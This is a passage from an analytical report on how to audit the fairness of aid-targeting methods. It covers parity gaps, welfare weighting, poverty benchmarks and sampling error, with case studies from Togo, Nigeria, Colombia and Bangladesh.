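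The width of the box matters as much as its position, because a group's median can be exactly zero while many of its members are ranked far from where they belong. The Togo study also reports the Spearman correlation between the true and predicted rankings. Its formula uses the squares of the same rank differences, so the typical (root mean square) residual is about √((1 − correlation)/6). In the nationwide simulation, phone-based targeting had a correlation of 0.45, so its typical residual was about 0.30, or 300 positions in a ranking of 1,000 households. For the proxy means test, with a correlation of 0.72, it was about 0.22, and for a lottery it would be 0.41.

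A shifted box is not in itself evidence that a method treats a group differently. Any imperfect method tends to place the poorest people too high, because there is little room to place them too low. A lottery is the extreme case, since on average it puts everyone in the middle. If a group's true average position is 30% of the way up the ranking, its average residual under a lottery would be +0.2, even though a lottery ignores group membership. To separate this effect from bias against the group, an evaluator can compare people from different groups who have the same true rank.

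### Weighting errors by depth of poverty

The parity gap and recall both depend on a yes-or-no definition of poverty. *Measurement and Interpretation* objects to such definitions because they treat confusing someone at the 19th percentile with someone at the 21st as equal to confusing someone at the 5th with someone at the 60th. Mistakes near the cut-off are much more common but matter much less.

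Economists have a standard family of poverty measures, named after Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, that can take depth into account:

P_α = (1/n) Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

z is the poverty line, yᵢ is the consumption of poor person i, and n is the size of the population. The sum runs over the poor. The formula gives the poverty rate when α = 0 and the average shortfall when α = 1. When α = 2, it squares each shortfall, so the deepest poverty counts most.

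The ten-person economy has a poverty line of $20, four poor people (with $6, $8, $11 and $15) and a budget of $30. In three versions of the programme, two people get $15 each. The money goes to the two poorest in the first version, to those with $8 and $11 in the second, and to those with $11 and $15 in the third. Each version lifts both recipients over the line, so the poverty rate falls from 40% to 20%. The squared measure falls from 0.112 to 0.027 in the first version, to 0.055 in the second, and only to 0.085 in the third.

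Dietrich and colleagues put weights of this kind on targeting errors. They value a payment to a household with consumption y at (z/y)^ρ, where z is the poverty line and ρ measures how strongly a society dislikes inequality. With ρ = 1, a payment to a household at half the poverty line counts double, and one to a household at twice the line counts half. With ρ = 0, all payments count the same, so targeting errors cause no welfare loss. They simulated a budget of one unit per truly poor household, split it equally among the households that a model selected, and compared the result with perfect selection.

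In Malawi, a machine learning model classified 81% of households correctly and a linear regression 80%, but the machine learning model produced the larger welfare loss. This was because it selected more households, which made each payment smaller. If every selected household had received one full unit, the machine learning model would have done better.

Payment size also matters in the two case studies, which examine errors in the survey data used to build the tests. The Tanzanian data came from an experiment that randomly assigned households to different ways of reporting consumption. People reporting from memory tend to leave things out, especially in large households, where one person does not know what everyone else consumed. Large households therefore look poorer than they are, and a formula fitted to these answers gives small households too low a priority.

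Of the two Tanzanian tests, the one based on memory reached more poor households (93 against 75). But because it selected 159 households with a budget of 118 units, each received only 0.74 units, and the poor households together received 69 units, compared with 76 under the other test. Its welfare loss was about 5 percentage points higher overall, about 8 points higher for smaller households and less than 3 points higher for larger ones.

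The Malawian survey ran for a full year, so Dietrich and colleagues could fit one test to households interviewed in the lean season and another to those interviewed around the harvest. They applied both to the same 1,125 harvest-season households, 676 of them poor. The lean-season test missed 43 poor households, compared with 90 for the harvest test, but it selected 855 households instead of 719, which cut the payment per household by about 16%. At ρ = 0.7 its welfare loss was almost 5 points higher, and more than two-thirds of the difference fell on smaller households.

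These results depend on the assumption that a fixed sum is split equally among everyone selected. If each household instead received a fixed payment, the tests that select more people would look better and cost more. Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of ρ is also a value judgement.

An evaluator can apply the same idea to groups without choosing ρ. For example, Groups A and B might each have 70 missed poor people, with those in Group A living on 90% of the poverty line and those in Group B on 50%. The total shortfall is 7 times the poverty line in Group A and 35 times in Group B, so Group B's unmet need is five times as large even though the counts are equal.

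### People and money

The parity gap counts places without weighting them by the size of the payment. In its first phase, which served informal workers in and around the capital, Novissi paid women 12,250 CFA francs a month and men 10,500. If women were half of the poor and held 46% of the places, they would be 4 points short of their share of places but would receive 49.8% of the money at these rates.

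## The poverty benchmark and the people missing from the data

A programme's records show whom it selected from a group, but the group's poverty rate has to come from a survey, and any error in that rate carries over into the parity gap. If a survey puts a group's poverty rate at 35% when the true figure is 30%, the group's gap will be 5 points too low, regardless of whom the programme selected.

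### Consumption, assets and predicted consumption

Consumption is the usual poverty benchmark, but it is slow to measure. For the 2018–2019 survey that Aiken and colleagues used in Togo, interviewers spent about three hours with each household and asked about more than 200 food and non-food items.

An asset index is quicker to collect because the interviewer only asks what the household owns. Analysts combine the answers into one score with principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to the possessions that vary together most strongly. The weights do not depend on consumption, so the index can rank households differently than consumption data would. In the Togo survey, an index of 24 assets and the consumption data agreed on only 54% of the poorest 29% of households, so switching benchmarks would replace almost half of the households classified as poor.

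A third option is to treat a proxy means test as the truth. When Aiken and colleagues evaluated the rural phase of Novissi, they had only a 40-minute phone survey, which could not cover consumption. They used 12 traits to predict each respondent's consumption and counted those with the lowest predictions as poor. The test explained about 48% of the variation in log consumption, which is typical. National tests in Indonesia, Peru and Jamaica explain 41% to 66%, and Yamin's regressions for nine African countries explained from 12% in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso. But national tests get part of their explanatory power from the difference between urban and rural areas, and a test designed only for rural Togo explained 17% of the variation there.

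Methods tend to look more accurate when the benchmark is itself a prediction. When Aiken and colleagues repeated their nationwide simulation with the proxy means test as the benchmark, every method appeared more accurate. One likely reason is that the test and the methods share information. The test included the household's prefecture, a large administrative area, and selecting whole prefectures did better than selecting the much smaller cantons in the rural evaluation, which used the test as its benchmark. Cantons did better in the nationwide evaluation against consumption.

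An evaluation can also miss a parity gap if its poverty benchmark uses the same information as the programme. Suppose that 100 of a district's 200 widows are poor by consumption, but many still own the house and furniture they had before their husbands died, so a proxy means test classifies only 60 as poor. A programme that uses this test selects those 60, or 30% of the widows. If the evaluator also uses the test as the benchmark, 30% of the widows count as poor and the gap is 30 − 30 = 0. Measured against consumption, 50% are poor and the gap is 30 − 50 = −20 percentage points.

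A benchmark can also create false gaps even when its error rates are the same in every group. In the nationwide simulation, the proxy means test found 63% of the poorest 29% of households and wrongly included about 15% of the others. Suppose one group has a poverty rate of 50% and another of 10%, and a programme selects exactly those shares. A benchmark with the test's error rates would put the poverty rates at 39% and 20%, because the errors move each group's estimated rate towards the average. The poorer group would appear over-targeted by 11 percentage points and the richer one under-targeted by 10, although the programme has no parity gap.

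### Household size

Even with consumption data, which households seem poorest depends on how the analyst adjusts for household size. A couple living on $4 a day has $2 per person, and a family of two adults and six children living on $12 a day has $1.50 per person, so the family seems poorer. But children need less than adults. An adult-equivalence scale that counts each child as half an adult gives the family five adult equivalents and $2.40 for each, which makes the couple seem poorer. And eight people can share a roof and a stove. Dividing by the square root of household size, a common way to allow for sharing, also makes the couple seem poorer ($2.83 against $4.24).

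Suppose a district has 500 people in large households, 200 of them poor by consumption per person, and 500 in small households, 100 of them poor. A programme that selects 200 people from large households and 100 from small ones has no parity gap. If the evaluator adopts a scale that allows for sharing within households, and moves the poverty line so that 300 people are still poor, there might be 150 poor people in each group. The gap would then be +10 points for people in large households and −10 for people in small ones. The same shift could appear between other groups, such as households headed by women and by men, if they differ in average size.

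Dietrich and colleagues show that the choice of adjustment matters, though they do not say which is right, since the savings from living together vary from place to place. In their Tanzanian data, the recall error accounted for about 40% of the welfare loss that smaller households suffered from targeting mistakes. The share rose to 80% when they divided consumption by the square root of household size instead.

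The way interviewers collect consumption data can also shift one group's poverty rate more than another's. Households in the Tanzanian experiment were randomly assigned to report in diaries or from memory, so the two sets of households should have been equally poor. But among households with more than five members, the poverty rate was 52% when they kept diaries and 64% when they reported from memory. Among smaller households, the rates were 26% and 29%. A programme that selected 52% of the larger households and 26% of the smaller ones would have no gaps measured against the diary rates, but gaps of −12 and −3 points measured against the memory rates.

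Poverty rates also vary by season. In Malawi, 77% of larger households were poor around the harvest and 84% in the lean season, while among smaller households the rate rose from 46% to 57%. If a programme's selection stayed the same all year, the gap would be 11 points lower for smaller households and 7 points lower for larger ones in a lean-season audit than in a harvest-season one.

### Poor people in households that are not poor

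Consumption surveys usually record what a household consumes, and poverty estimates based on them usually divide that equally among its members, so either everyone in the household is counted as poor or nobody is. The World Bank estimates that 11.4% of women and 10.9% of men worldwide live in extreme poverty, and explains that the method makes the two rates nearly identical, because most countries measure welfare by household.

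Surveys rarely record who in a household consumes what, so economists estimate each person's share. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring poverty within the household* describes a method that needs data on only one good whose user is obvious, such as women's clothing. Aminjonov, Bargain and Colacce (2025) used estimates of this kind for many countries and found that women receive about one-fifth less than men and have a 60% higher poverty rate. Depending on the measure, 13% to 32% of global consumption inequality is within households.

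A difference of that size could hide a large gap. Suppose a district has equal numbers of women and men, nearly all in mixed households, and 48% of the women and 30% of the men are poor. Household data would show a poverty rate of about 39% for both. If a programme selected 39% of each, an audit based on those data would find no parity gap, but the true gaps would be −9 points for women and +9 for men.

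Results for single countries are similar. *Measuring individual poverty within households*, by Bose-Duker, Gaddis and colleagues, found that consumption per person understated poverty in Albania, Bangladesh, Bulgaria and Malawi, particularly among women and children. *Measuring Poverty within Filipino Households*, by Albert, Dacuycuy and colleagues (2024), studied how families in the Philippines share resources. Women receive only 25% to 43% of a household's resources and each child may receive as little as 7% to 19%, according to Manila Bulletin's *PIDS flags hidden poverty in non-poor households* (2026). In a family of five, an equal share would be 20%. Aminjonov and colleagues attribute part of the children's disadvantage to smaller needs and to siblings sharing things, rather than to real deprivation.

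The number of poor people living in non-poor households depends on how poverty is defined. A survey in Senegal came close to measuring it directly by recording consumption separately for the smaller units within a household that manage their own budgets. INRAE's *Senegal*, a summary from a French public research institute, reports that 13.4% of poor people lived in non-poor households, and that they were on average less deprived than other poor people. Paris School of Economics' *Inequality, poverty and the intra-household allocation of consumption in Senegal* notes that this figure is uncertain because it is very sensitive to errors in measuring consumption.

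The numbers are much higher for undernutrition. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2019) found in *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children* that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children in sub-Saharan Africa live outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half outside the poorest 40%. If undernutrition were unrelated to household wealth, the shares would be 80% and 60%. Unequal sharing within households is only part of the explanation, because disease can leave people undernourished in better-off households too. The finding matters most for programmes meant to reduce hunger.

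In Togo, Novissi paid individuals, and several members of a household could register with their own SIM cards and voter IDs. But the 2018–2019 survey, in which women made up only 28% of respondents, measured consumption by household, and the audit grouped households by their heads. A poor wife in a better-off man's household is therefore counted as part of a non-poor, male-headed household, and a programme could miss all such women without changing any gap the audit measures.

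### Sampling error

A survey also covers only some of the people in a group, so a gap calculated from it differs from the true gap by chance. Each surveyed household contributes +1 to the numerator if the programme selects it and it is not poor, −1 if it is poor and the programme misses it, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these contributions. In a simple random sample, its 95% interval is approximately

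gap ± 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

where a and b are the shares of the group that are false positives and false negatives, and n is the number of households surveyed. If both shares are 15%, the interval for 100 households is 1.96 × √(0.30/100), or about 11 points either side of the gap. Phone-based targeting in the nationwide Togo simulation, where recall was 50%, had almost these error rates (14.5% each).

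| Households surveyed in the group | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±10.7 |
| 400 | ±5.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.4 |
| 3,000 | ±2.0 |

The same formula applies to the gaps of +5 and −3.3 points for Groups A and B in the imaginary district. If those figures came from samples of 400 and 600 households in a much larger district, the intervals would be ±6.2 and ±3.6 points, so neither gap would be distinguishable from zero.

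Real surveys are usually less precise than the formula suggests, because interviewers visit clusters of neighbours, who tend to resemble each other. In Togo they interviewed 12 households in each of 540 areas. A hundred households from one ethnic group could come from only nine or ten areas, and the group's measured gap would depend heavily on which areas the survey included. Auditing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If none of 20 groups has a real gap, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one measured gap falls outside its 95% interval is 64%.

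Adding up absolute gaps makes this problem worse because chance errors no longer cancel. If a group's true gap is zero, its measured gap is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the absolute value averages about 0.8 times the standard error. For 100 households with the error rates above, the standard error is 5.5 points and the average absolute gap is 4.4 points. Ten such groups would have an absolute demographic deviance of about 44 points even if the programme treated them all equally. With 1,000 households in each group, it would still be about 14 points.

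*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proved that several common summaries of differences between groups are too high on average for this reason, especially when some groups are small. The paper studied measures such as accuracy and false positive rates, but the argument applies equally to parity gaps. Soman and colleagues averaged absolute demographic deviance over 50 simulations, each with a test sample of 1,149 households spread over the regions of Togo. Averaging made their results more stable but did not remove the bias, so chance would still have raised every average.

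Bootstrapping gives a reasonable interval for a single gap but can fail for a measure that summarizes the gaps across groups. Each resample adds chance variation to the variation already in the survey, so Lum and colleagues found that the intervals often missed the true value. They recommend using the variance of the groups' results because its bias is easy to calculate. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. With ten groups of 100 households each, the squared standard error is about 30. If the variance of the measured gaps is 40, the true variance is about 10, which is a standard deviation of about 3 points instead of 6. A second correction removes the variation that bootstrapping adds. On an income dataset that fairness researchers often use to test methods, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences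 between groups and the corrected one did not.

### People the programme never scores

A larger sample does not help if it leaves out the people a programme is most likely to miss. To simulate phone-based targeting, Aiken and colleagues needed each household's phone records. Of the 6,171 households in the 2018–2019 survey, 4,618 gave a phone number, and 4,171 of these numbers had been active in the previous three months. The parity audit covered only these 4,171 households, and the 2,000 it left out were poorer on average. Average consumption was $2.59 a day in the included households, $2.21 in those whose number had no recent activity and $1.75 in those that gave no number. Some households in the last group may have owned a phone but declined to share the number.

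Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, uses that term for cases in which an algorithm cannot make a prediction about someone because it lacks the person's data. She uses the standard regression equation, Y = Xβ + ε, to distinguish exclusion from algorithmic bias. Discussions of bias mostly concern β, the weights learned from other people, while exclusion occurs when X, the person's own data, is missing. She attributes exclusion to sparse or fragmented data, both of which are more common among poorer people. They use digital services less, and they change phone numbers and addresses more often, which makes their records harder to link. Missing predictions are common even in rich countries. When researchers asked 14 data brokers for the age and gender of people in a panel of 35,000, ten of the brokers had predictions for fewer than 1,500.

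Novissi's rural phase depended on phones from registration to payment, and people could drop out at each of these stages.

| Stage | Share who passed |
|---|---|
| Having a phone | 65% of adults; 85% of households |
| Having a voter ID | 83–98% of adults |
| Using the SIM card in the months before scoring | 72–97% of those who registered |
| Knowing about the programme and trying to register | 35–46% |
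| Completing registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Selection by the phone model | 47% of the poorest 29% |

The gap in phone ownership between men and women was widest in the countryside, where 71% of men and 33% of women had a phone. These figures date from 2018–2019 and may overstate the barrier, since more people owned phones by 2020 and people in Togo often share them. Several people could register on one phone if each had a SIM card and a voter ID. The estimates of recent use are fragmented in practice. Only about 2.5% of numbers are new in a typical month, but 27% of registered numbers had no earlier activity to score, probably because people had bought a SIM card to register or used one they rarely called from.

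The shares cannot simply be multiplied, because the same people may fail at several stages. Aiken and colleagues estimated the overlap from the 2020 phone survey, which left out anyone without a phone. Among the poorest 29% of respondents, 60% tried to register, 47% succeeded, and 29% would also have been selected by the phone model. Some of these losses were not mistakes, because the people who tried to register were poorer on average than those who did not. Only 35% of the numbers drawn for the survey led to a completed interview. The analysts gave more weight to the kinds of subscribers who rarely answered, but they could identify those kinds only from phone records.

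An audit that covers only phone owners can therefore report parity for a programme that treats two groups very differently. Suppose that 30% of rural women and 30% of rural men are poor, whether or not they own a phone, and that the programme selects 30% of the phone owners in each group. Among phone owners, the gap (the share selected minus the share who are poor) is zero for both groups. But only 33% of the women and 71% of the men own phones, so the programme selects 9.9% of all the women and 21.3% of all the men. Among all rural people, the gaps are about −20 percentage points for women and −9 for men.

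Phone owners tend to be better off, so the real gaps would probably be wider. If 45% of people without phones were poor, the gaps would be about −30 and −13 points. In the original example, part of each gap exists only because there are too few places, and the share-of-beneficiaries form leaves that part out. If there are as many women as men, women make up half of the poor but hold only 32% of the places, a shortfall of 18 points.

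To detect such a shortfall, an evaluator has to keep everyone in the survey and count people without a score as not selected. In Togo, that would mean putting the 2,000 missing households back into the sample. Aiken and colleagues left them out because Novissi paid through mobile money, so people without phone access could not receive it under any selection method. Leaving them out is fair when comparing methods for a programme already committed to paying by phone, but it does not measure how that commitment affects women and men.

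## Gaps measured in Togo, Nigeria and other programmes

Aiken and colleagues simulated two aid programmes in Togo but audited only the hypothetical one for fairness. The first was the rural expansion of Novissi, which the government and GiveDirectly launched in late 2020. The government chose the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, and a model using phone data picked out the poorest subscribers there. The second was a hypothetical nationwide programme with the same 29% quota, which the researchers tested on the 4,171 households they could match to phone records. They did not audit the rural programme because its phone survey did not record all the traits they wanted to compare.

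### Accuracy and parity in Togo

The researchers compared ten ways of filling the quota. For geographic targeting, they ranked prefectures using a 2017 survey and cantons using wealth estimated from satellite images. They selected whole areas, starting with the poorest, and held a lottery in the last area if there were not enough places left for everyone. The table gives the exclusion error of each method.

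| Who gets a place first | Nationwide simulation | Rural Novissi |
|---|---|---|
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 76% | 78% |
| Anyone, by lottery | 71% | 70% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 60% | 68% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 55% | 61% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 52% | 67% |
| People the phone model ranks poorest | 50% | 53% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 48% | 59% |
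| Households with the lowest asset index | 46% | 70% |
| Households with the worst score on a ten-question poverty scorecard | 40% | no data |
| Households a proxy means test ranks poorest | 37% | no data |

The two columns use different poverty benchmarks (consumption nationwide, a proxy means test in the rural areas), so they are only roughly comparable. Aiken (2024), in *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*, puts the usual exclusion error at 35–55% for programmes that aim at the poorest 20% and select them by proxy means test or by asking the community. Phone-based targeting, at 50% nationwide, is in the upper half of that range, even though the poorest 29% are an easier target than the poorest 20%.

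No method selected a share of every group equal to that group's poverty rate. The researchers sum this up as "no fairness through unawareness", meaning that leaving a trait such as ethnicity out of a formula does not make its results equal across ethnic groups. Geographic targeting produced the largest gaps, although its exclusion error was only 2 to 5 points higher than that of phone-based targeting. Two methods that miss almost the same number of poor people can therefore divide places between groups quite differently. The researchers plotted the gaps as bubbles, red for over-targeted groups and blue for under-targeted ones, with larger bubbles for larger gaps. The chart is useful for ranking the methods, but readers can judge less exactly how many points any one group gained or lost.

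The best-known fairness finding from the Togo study is that phone-based targeting did not make women systematically more likely than men to be wrongly excluded, and did not create large exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or household types. This finding rests mainly on rank residuals, the differences between households' predicted and actual wealth ranks. The model did not consistently rank female-headed households as richer than they were. Accuracy differed slightly between groups.

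The phone model missed half of all poor households. If its errors fell evenly, half of the poor households headed by women would get nothing, and the audit would still be correct to find no disadvantage for women.

The audit could also have missed a small disadvantage. Women made up 28% of the respondents in the full survey. If they headed the same share of the 4,171 households, the audit included about 1,170 female-headed households, and chance could move their parity gap by 3 points in either direction. A true gap of −2 points would mean 7% fewer places for these households and would be hard to distinguish from zero. For an ethnic group that made up 5% of the sample, chance could move the gap by about 7 points in either direction.

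The only evidence on women in the rural programme is indirect. Among respondents to the 2020 phone survey who got past each step towards payment, the share of women hardly changed until the last step, when the phone model selected recipients. A change at that point is not necessarily an error, since women in these cantons may have been poorer or richer than men. To determine whether it was, an evaluator would need the poverty rates of the women and men who registered.

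### Unequal shares under an ideal map in Nigeria

Geographic targeting also produced the gaps in Nigeria. The government wanted to pay people during the pandemic but had no register of who was poor, and it asked researchers to compare ways of choosing areas. The government then used satellite-based poverty maps in a cash transfer project for the urban poor, which began payments in January 2021 and was intended to reach one million recipients.

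Smythe and Blumenstock simulated a programme that pays every household in the poorest wards, Nigeria's smallest administrative units. They ranked the wards using three maps. The satellite map came from a machine learning model, and the survey map came from a 2018 health survey that visited only 13.8% of wards. For wards the survey missed, they used the average of households elsewhere in the same district or state. The ideal map came from the 2018–2019 living standards survey that also served as the benchmark, so it shows the best that ward targeting could do with correct data.

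The benchmark survey interviewed 22,110 households, but the fairness results depend on far fewer. To compare the maps on equal terms, the researchers limited the main simulations to the 464 wards that both surveys visited, about 5% of the country's 8,808. They note that the make-up of the poor in these wards may differ from that of the poor nationwide.

With 10% of the population selected, even the ideal map over-targeted Hausa speakers, who make up 40% of Nigerians, and under-targeted Igbo speakers, who make up 11%. All three maps under-targeted households headed by women. Better data cannot remove the gaps under the ideal map, because that map already identifies the poorest wards without error. These gaps come from selecting whole wards, and the researchers think the likely reason is that language groups and other groups live in different parts of the country.

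A programme can avoid almost all inclusion errors and still divide its places unevenly. In a smaller simulation with 7.3 million places, enough for a tenth of Nigeria's poor, the ideal ward map sent every transfer to a poor person. The satellite map sent 92% of transfers to poor people and the survey map 79%, so the satellite map reached almost a million more poor people.

That gain in accuracy did not visibly change the gaps between groups, which were similar in size and direction under the satellite and survey maps. The 95% intervals for the two maps overlapped for every group. Smythe and Blumenstock conclude that satellite maps did not make targeting less fair. The data support a slightly weaker claim, that any difference was too small for the sample to reveal. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is real. An interval for the difference itself would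 have been a sharper test, since both maps were tried on the same wards.

Selecting smaller areas had no consistent effect either. Gaps between religious groups were slightly smaller when the programme selected wards instead of districts, and gaps between age groups were slightly larger, but the intervals overlapped in both cases. Changing the programme's size altered the gaps slightly but gave none of the maps an advantage.

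### Putting the two audits on one scale

The gaps in Nigeria and Togo are not directly comparable because the two audits use different units. The Togo audit reports the parity gap in percentage points, while the Nigerian audit reports it as a percentage of the group's share of the poor. In the Nigerian audit, a result of −20% means that the group received a fifth fewer places than its share of the poor would justify.

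To convert this into a parity gap, with the poverty rate scaled down to the budget, multiply the relative figure by the programme's overall selection rate and by the ratio of the group's poverty rate to the average:

gap = relative gap × overall selection rate × (group's poverty rate/average poverty rate)

For a group of average poverty, a relative gap of −20% is −2 percentage points in the Nigerian simulation (−20% × the 10% selection rate). It would be −5.8 points in Togo, where the programme selected 29% of households. If such a group received no places at all, its gap would be −10 points in Nigeria and −29 in Togo. Comparing the Nigerian percentages directly with Togo's points would therefore overstate the Nigerian gaps.

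The poverty benchmarks differ too. The Togo audit measured consumption. Neither Nigerian map predicts consumption, so Smythe and Blumenstock built a wealth index from survey questions about living conditions and classed the 40.5% of households with the lowest scores as poor. Such an index usually describes a household as a whole, so a small household with few possessions looks poorer than it would by consumption per person. If female-headed households in Nigeria are smaller than average, this could account for part of their shortfall. It could explain the language gaps only if household sizes also differed between the language groups.

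### Error rates by group in Colombia and Bangladesh

Many programmes use proxy means tests. In *Algorithmic targeting of social policies*, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) studied those used in two developing countries. They estimated that machine learning could reach nearly a million more poor people on the same budget. But both the existing formulas and the new ones produced disparities between groups unless the designers explicitly required parity, and the local institutions they interviewed disagreed about which groups should have priority.

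The most striking differences between groups come from Colombia. *Colombia Case Study* (García, Galeano and León) examined Familias en Acción, which paid poor families with children from 1999 to 2023 on condition that the children attended school and health check-ups. The programme identified most families by their scores in the Sisbén registry, and Indigenous families from lists kept by their communities. The researchers used a 2023 national survey that asked families about their living conditions and whether they had received the transfer. They had no access to the Sisbén scores, so the exclusion errors they measured combine faults in the scoring formula, obstacles to enrolling and wrong survey answers.

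Among families with children in extreme income poverty, 79% did not receive the transfer. Some of these families may have known the programme by another name. When García and colleagues also counted its successor and a pandemic transfer, the exclusion error fell to 71%.

The study compares the traits of poor families that received the transfer with those of poor families that did not. We can calculate recall for each group from these figures and the overall exclusion error. Of every 1,000 extremely poor families, 206 received the transfer and 794 did not. Migrants headed about 1 of the 206 recipient families (0.65%) and about 66 of the 794 others (8.37%), so the programme reached about 2% of extremely poor families with a migrant head. The table repeats the calculation for other groups.

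| Extremely poor families with children | Number per 1,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Head has no identity document | 57 | 1% |
| Head is a migrant | 68 | 2% |
| Urban home | 603 | 17% |
| Head is Indigenous | 118 | 20% |
| Head is a man | 452 | 20% |
| Head is a woman | 548 | 21% |
| Rural home | 397 | 25% |
| Head is Afro-Colombian | 126 | 26% |
| All | 1,000 | 21% |

The programme missed almost every family whose head was a migrant or had no identity document. Sisbén requires a valid document and six months at a permanent address, so many of these families could not get a score. But they account for little of the total exclusion error. The programme also missed 78% of the 932 families without a migrant head.

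The small differences in the table are less reliable. García and colleagues report 1.7 million observations for extremely poor families, which must be the number of families the survey represents, not the number interviewed. Using it as the sample size makes their standard errors far too small, so almost every difference they list appears statistically significant. The difference of about one point between Indigenous families and the average could easily be due to chance.

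García and colleagues also ran a regression that compared families with similar incomes, numbers of children, education and type of municipality. In that comparison, extremely poor families with an Afro-Colombian head were 1 point less likely to receive the transfer, and rural families were 5.5 points less likely, although both groups have above-average recall in the table. Recipients had more children and lived in smaller municipalities than other poor families, and the regression removes the advantage that came with those traits. A parity gap would include that advantage, because it doesn't account for the reasons a group's selection rate is high or low.

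Comparing ethnic groups or sexes would not show why the poorest families did badly. The poorest tenth of households accounted for 10.2% of recipients and the second-poorest tenth for 18.0%. The study's text describes these as coverage rates, but the figures for all ten groups add up to 100%, so they must be shares of recipients. The poorest tenth received about as many places as it would have in a lottery among all households.

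*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing aid recipients in Bangladesh: a proxy means test, phone-based targeting, and community-based targeting, in which residents meet and agree on who is poorest. The programme paid 30,000 taka (about $300) each to 22,000 households in the Cox's Bazar district and aimed to reach the poorest 21%. The researchers surveyed the consumption of about 5,000 households and held meetings of 12 to 25 residents in 180 neighbourhoods. Community-based targeting missed 74% of the poorest households, compared with 48% for the proxy means test, 68% for phone records and 79% for a lottery.

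Aiken and colleagues regressed each method's selections on household traits and consumption for 1,252 households. Community meetings were about 12 percentage points more likely to select a household headed by a widow or widower than a similar household with the same consumption. The proxy means test and the phone model did not favour widowed heads. Residents may have known about hardship that a consumption survey does not record, or they may have believed that widows should come first. In either case, an evaluator who used consumption as the benchmark would count this preference as over-targeting if widowed people were no poorer than others by that measure.

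Differences in the treatment of female-headed households and of households from an ethnic or religious minority were not statistically significant for any method, but the estimates for minorities are too imprecise to rule out a large gap. In the regression for phone-based targeting, a minority household was 7 percentage points less likely to be selected than a similar majority household, with a 95% interval from 21 points less likely to 7 points more likely. Since the programme selected only 21% of households overall, the data are compatible with both a severe disadvantage and a moderate advantage. The estimate for community meetings is closer to zero, at −1 point, but its interval is equally wide.

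The proxy means test was the most accurate method for every type of household the researchers examined, and phone-based targeting was usually more accurate than community-based targeting. Both phone-based and community-based targeting were slightly more accurate among majority households than among minority households.

The Bangladesh comparison, unlike the Togo audit, kept households without a phone score in the sample and ranked them last for aid. Only 6% of households lacked a score, and the 4% without a phone were no poorer than the rest, so phone ownership made less difference there than it could have in rural Togo.

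### Common findings and missing groups

The Togo and Nigeria audits measured parity gaps. The Colombian and Bangladeshi studies compared groups using error rates, regressions or both. Their results cannot be converted directly into parity gaps, because calculating a gap also requires the number of non-poor people selected from each group. The Colombian figures by group, for example, cover only poor families.

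| | Togo | Nigeria | Colombia | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection studied | Simulated, nationwide | Simulated, by ward | Actual receipt | Simulated, one district |
| Poverty benchmark | Consumption | Wealth index | Income; also a multidimensional index | Consumption |
| Comparison between groups | Parity gap in points; rank residuals | Relative gap in shares | Traits of poor recipients and non-recipients; regression | Regression; accuracy by group |
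| Clearest difference | Large gaps under geographic targeting | Hausa speakers over-targeted, Igbo speakers and households with a female head under-targeted | Migrants and people without documents almost all missed | Communities favoured widows and widowers |

In all the studies, the choice of method affected which groups got places and no method was neutral, but the groups that lost out differed. Households headed by women were under-targeted in Nigeria, but the phone model in Togo did not systematically rank them too high, the Colombian programme reached them about as often as other families, and in Bangladesh the differences were within the margin of error. An audit in one country is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the programmes use the same type of data.

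Joshua Blumenstock of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the Togo, Nigeria and Bangladesh papers and the ten-country study of satellite maps. In each of the three countries, the researchers were helping to design the programme or choose its method, which gave them data that outsiders rarely get. They published results unfavourable to their own methods, such as the phone model's high exclusion errors, but independent teams have yet to repeat much of this work.

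Those three studies are simulations that include only people already in the data and treat everyone selected as paid. Only the Colombian study asked families whether they had received money, and its largest disparities came from paperwork that a simulation leaves out. The 50% exclusion error in Togo was also calculated as if everyone registers, but in the rural programme only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of those who tried failed.

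Some newer work on targeting does not consider groups. In simulations for Ethiopia, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues looked for the combination of data collection, programme size and payment that would do the most good in total. They left fairness constraints for future research.

The Togo audit examined disability, which the group comparisons for Nigeria and Colombia left out, and only the Colombian study covered migrants. Togo's "vulnerable" category includes anyone with at least one of five traits, so a widow of 70 with a disability counts the same as a healthy woman of 30, and the average could hide a shortfall among people with several disadvantages. In Nigeria, the benchmark survey had no households in 77% of wards. Smythe and Blumenstock found that the satellite map was less accurate in very remote areas, where they had the least data to check whether any group lost out.

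All four studies also classify people by the head of their household, so they cannot measure gaps between people who live together. García and colleagues interviewed a mother in the Colombian city of Quibdó whose sister had lost her job, could no longer pay rent and had moved in with her. The sister lived in extreme poverty but could not qualify on her own because Sisbén scores the household as a whole.

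## Why a targeting method favours one group over another

The audits found no group that lost out everywhere, partly because prediction errors can push a parity gap in either direction. Some models estimate correctly how much poorer one group is than another but miss most of the differences between people within each group, so they select too many people from the poorer group. This error can be called within-group blurring. Other models underestimate the difference between the groups and select too few people from the poorer one, which can be called between-group blurring.

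### One population, two opposite errors

Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size. In each group the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is −0.5 in the poorer group and +0.5 in the richer one. A programme has places for 30% of the population, and the evaluator counts the poorest 30% as poor. The poverty line c then has to satisfy

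½Φ(c + 0.5) + ½Φ(c − 0.5) = 0.30

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The solution is c = −0.59, and the poverty rates are 46% and 14%.

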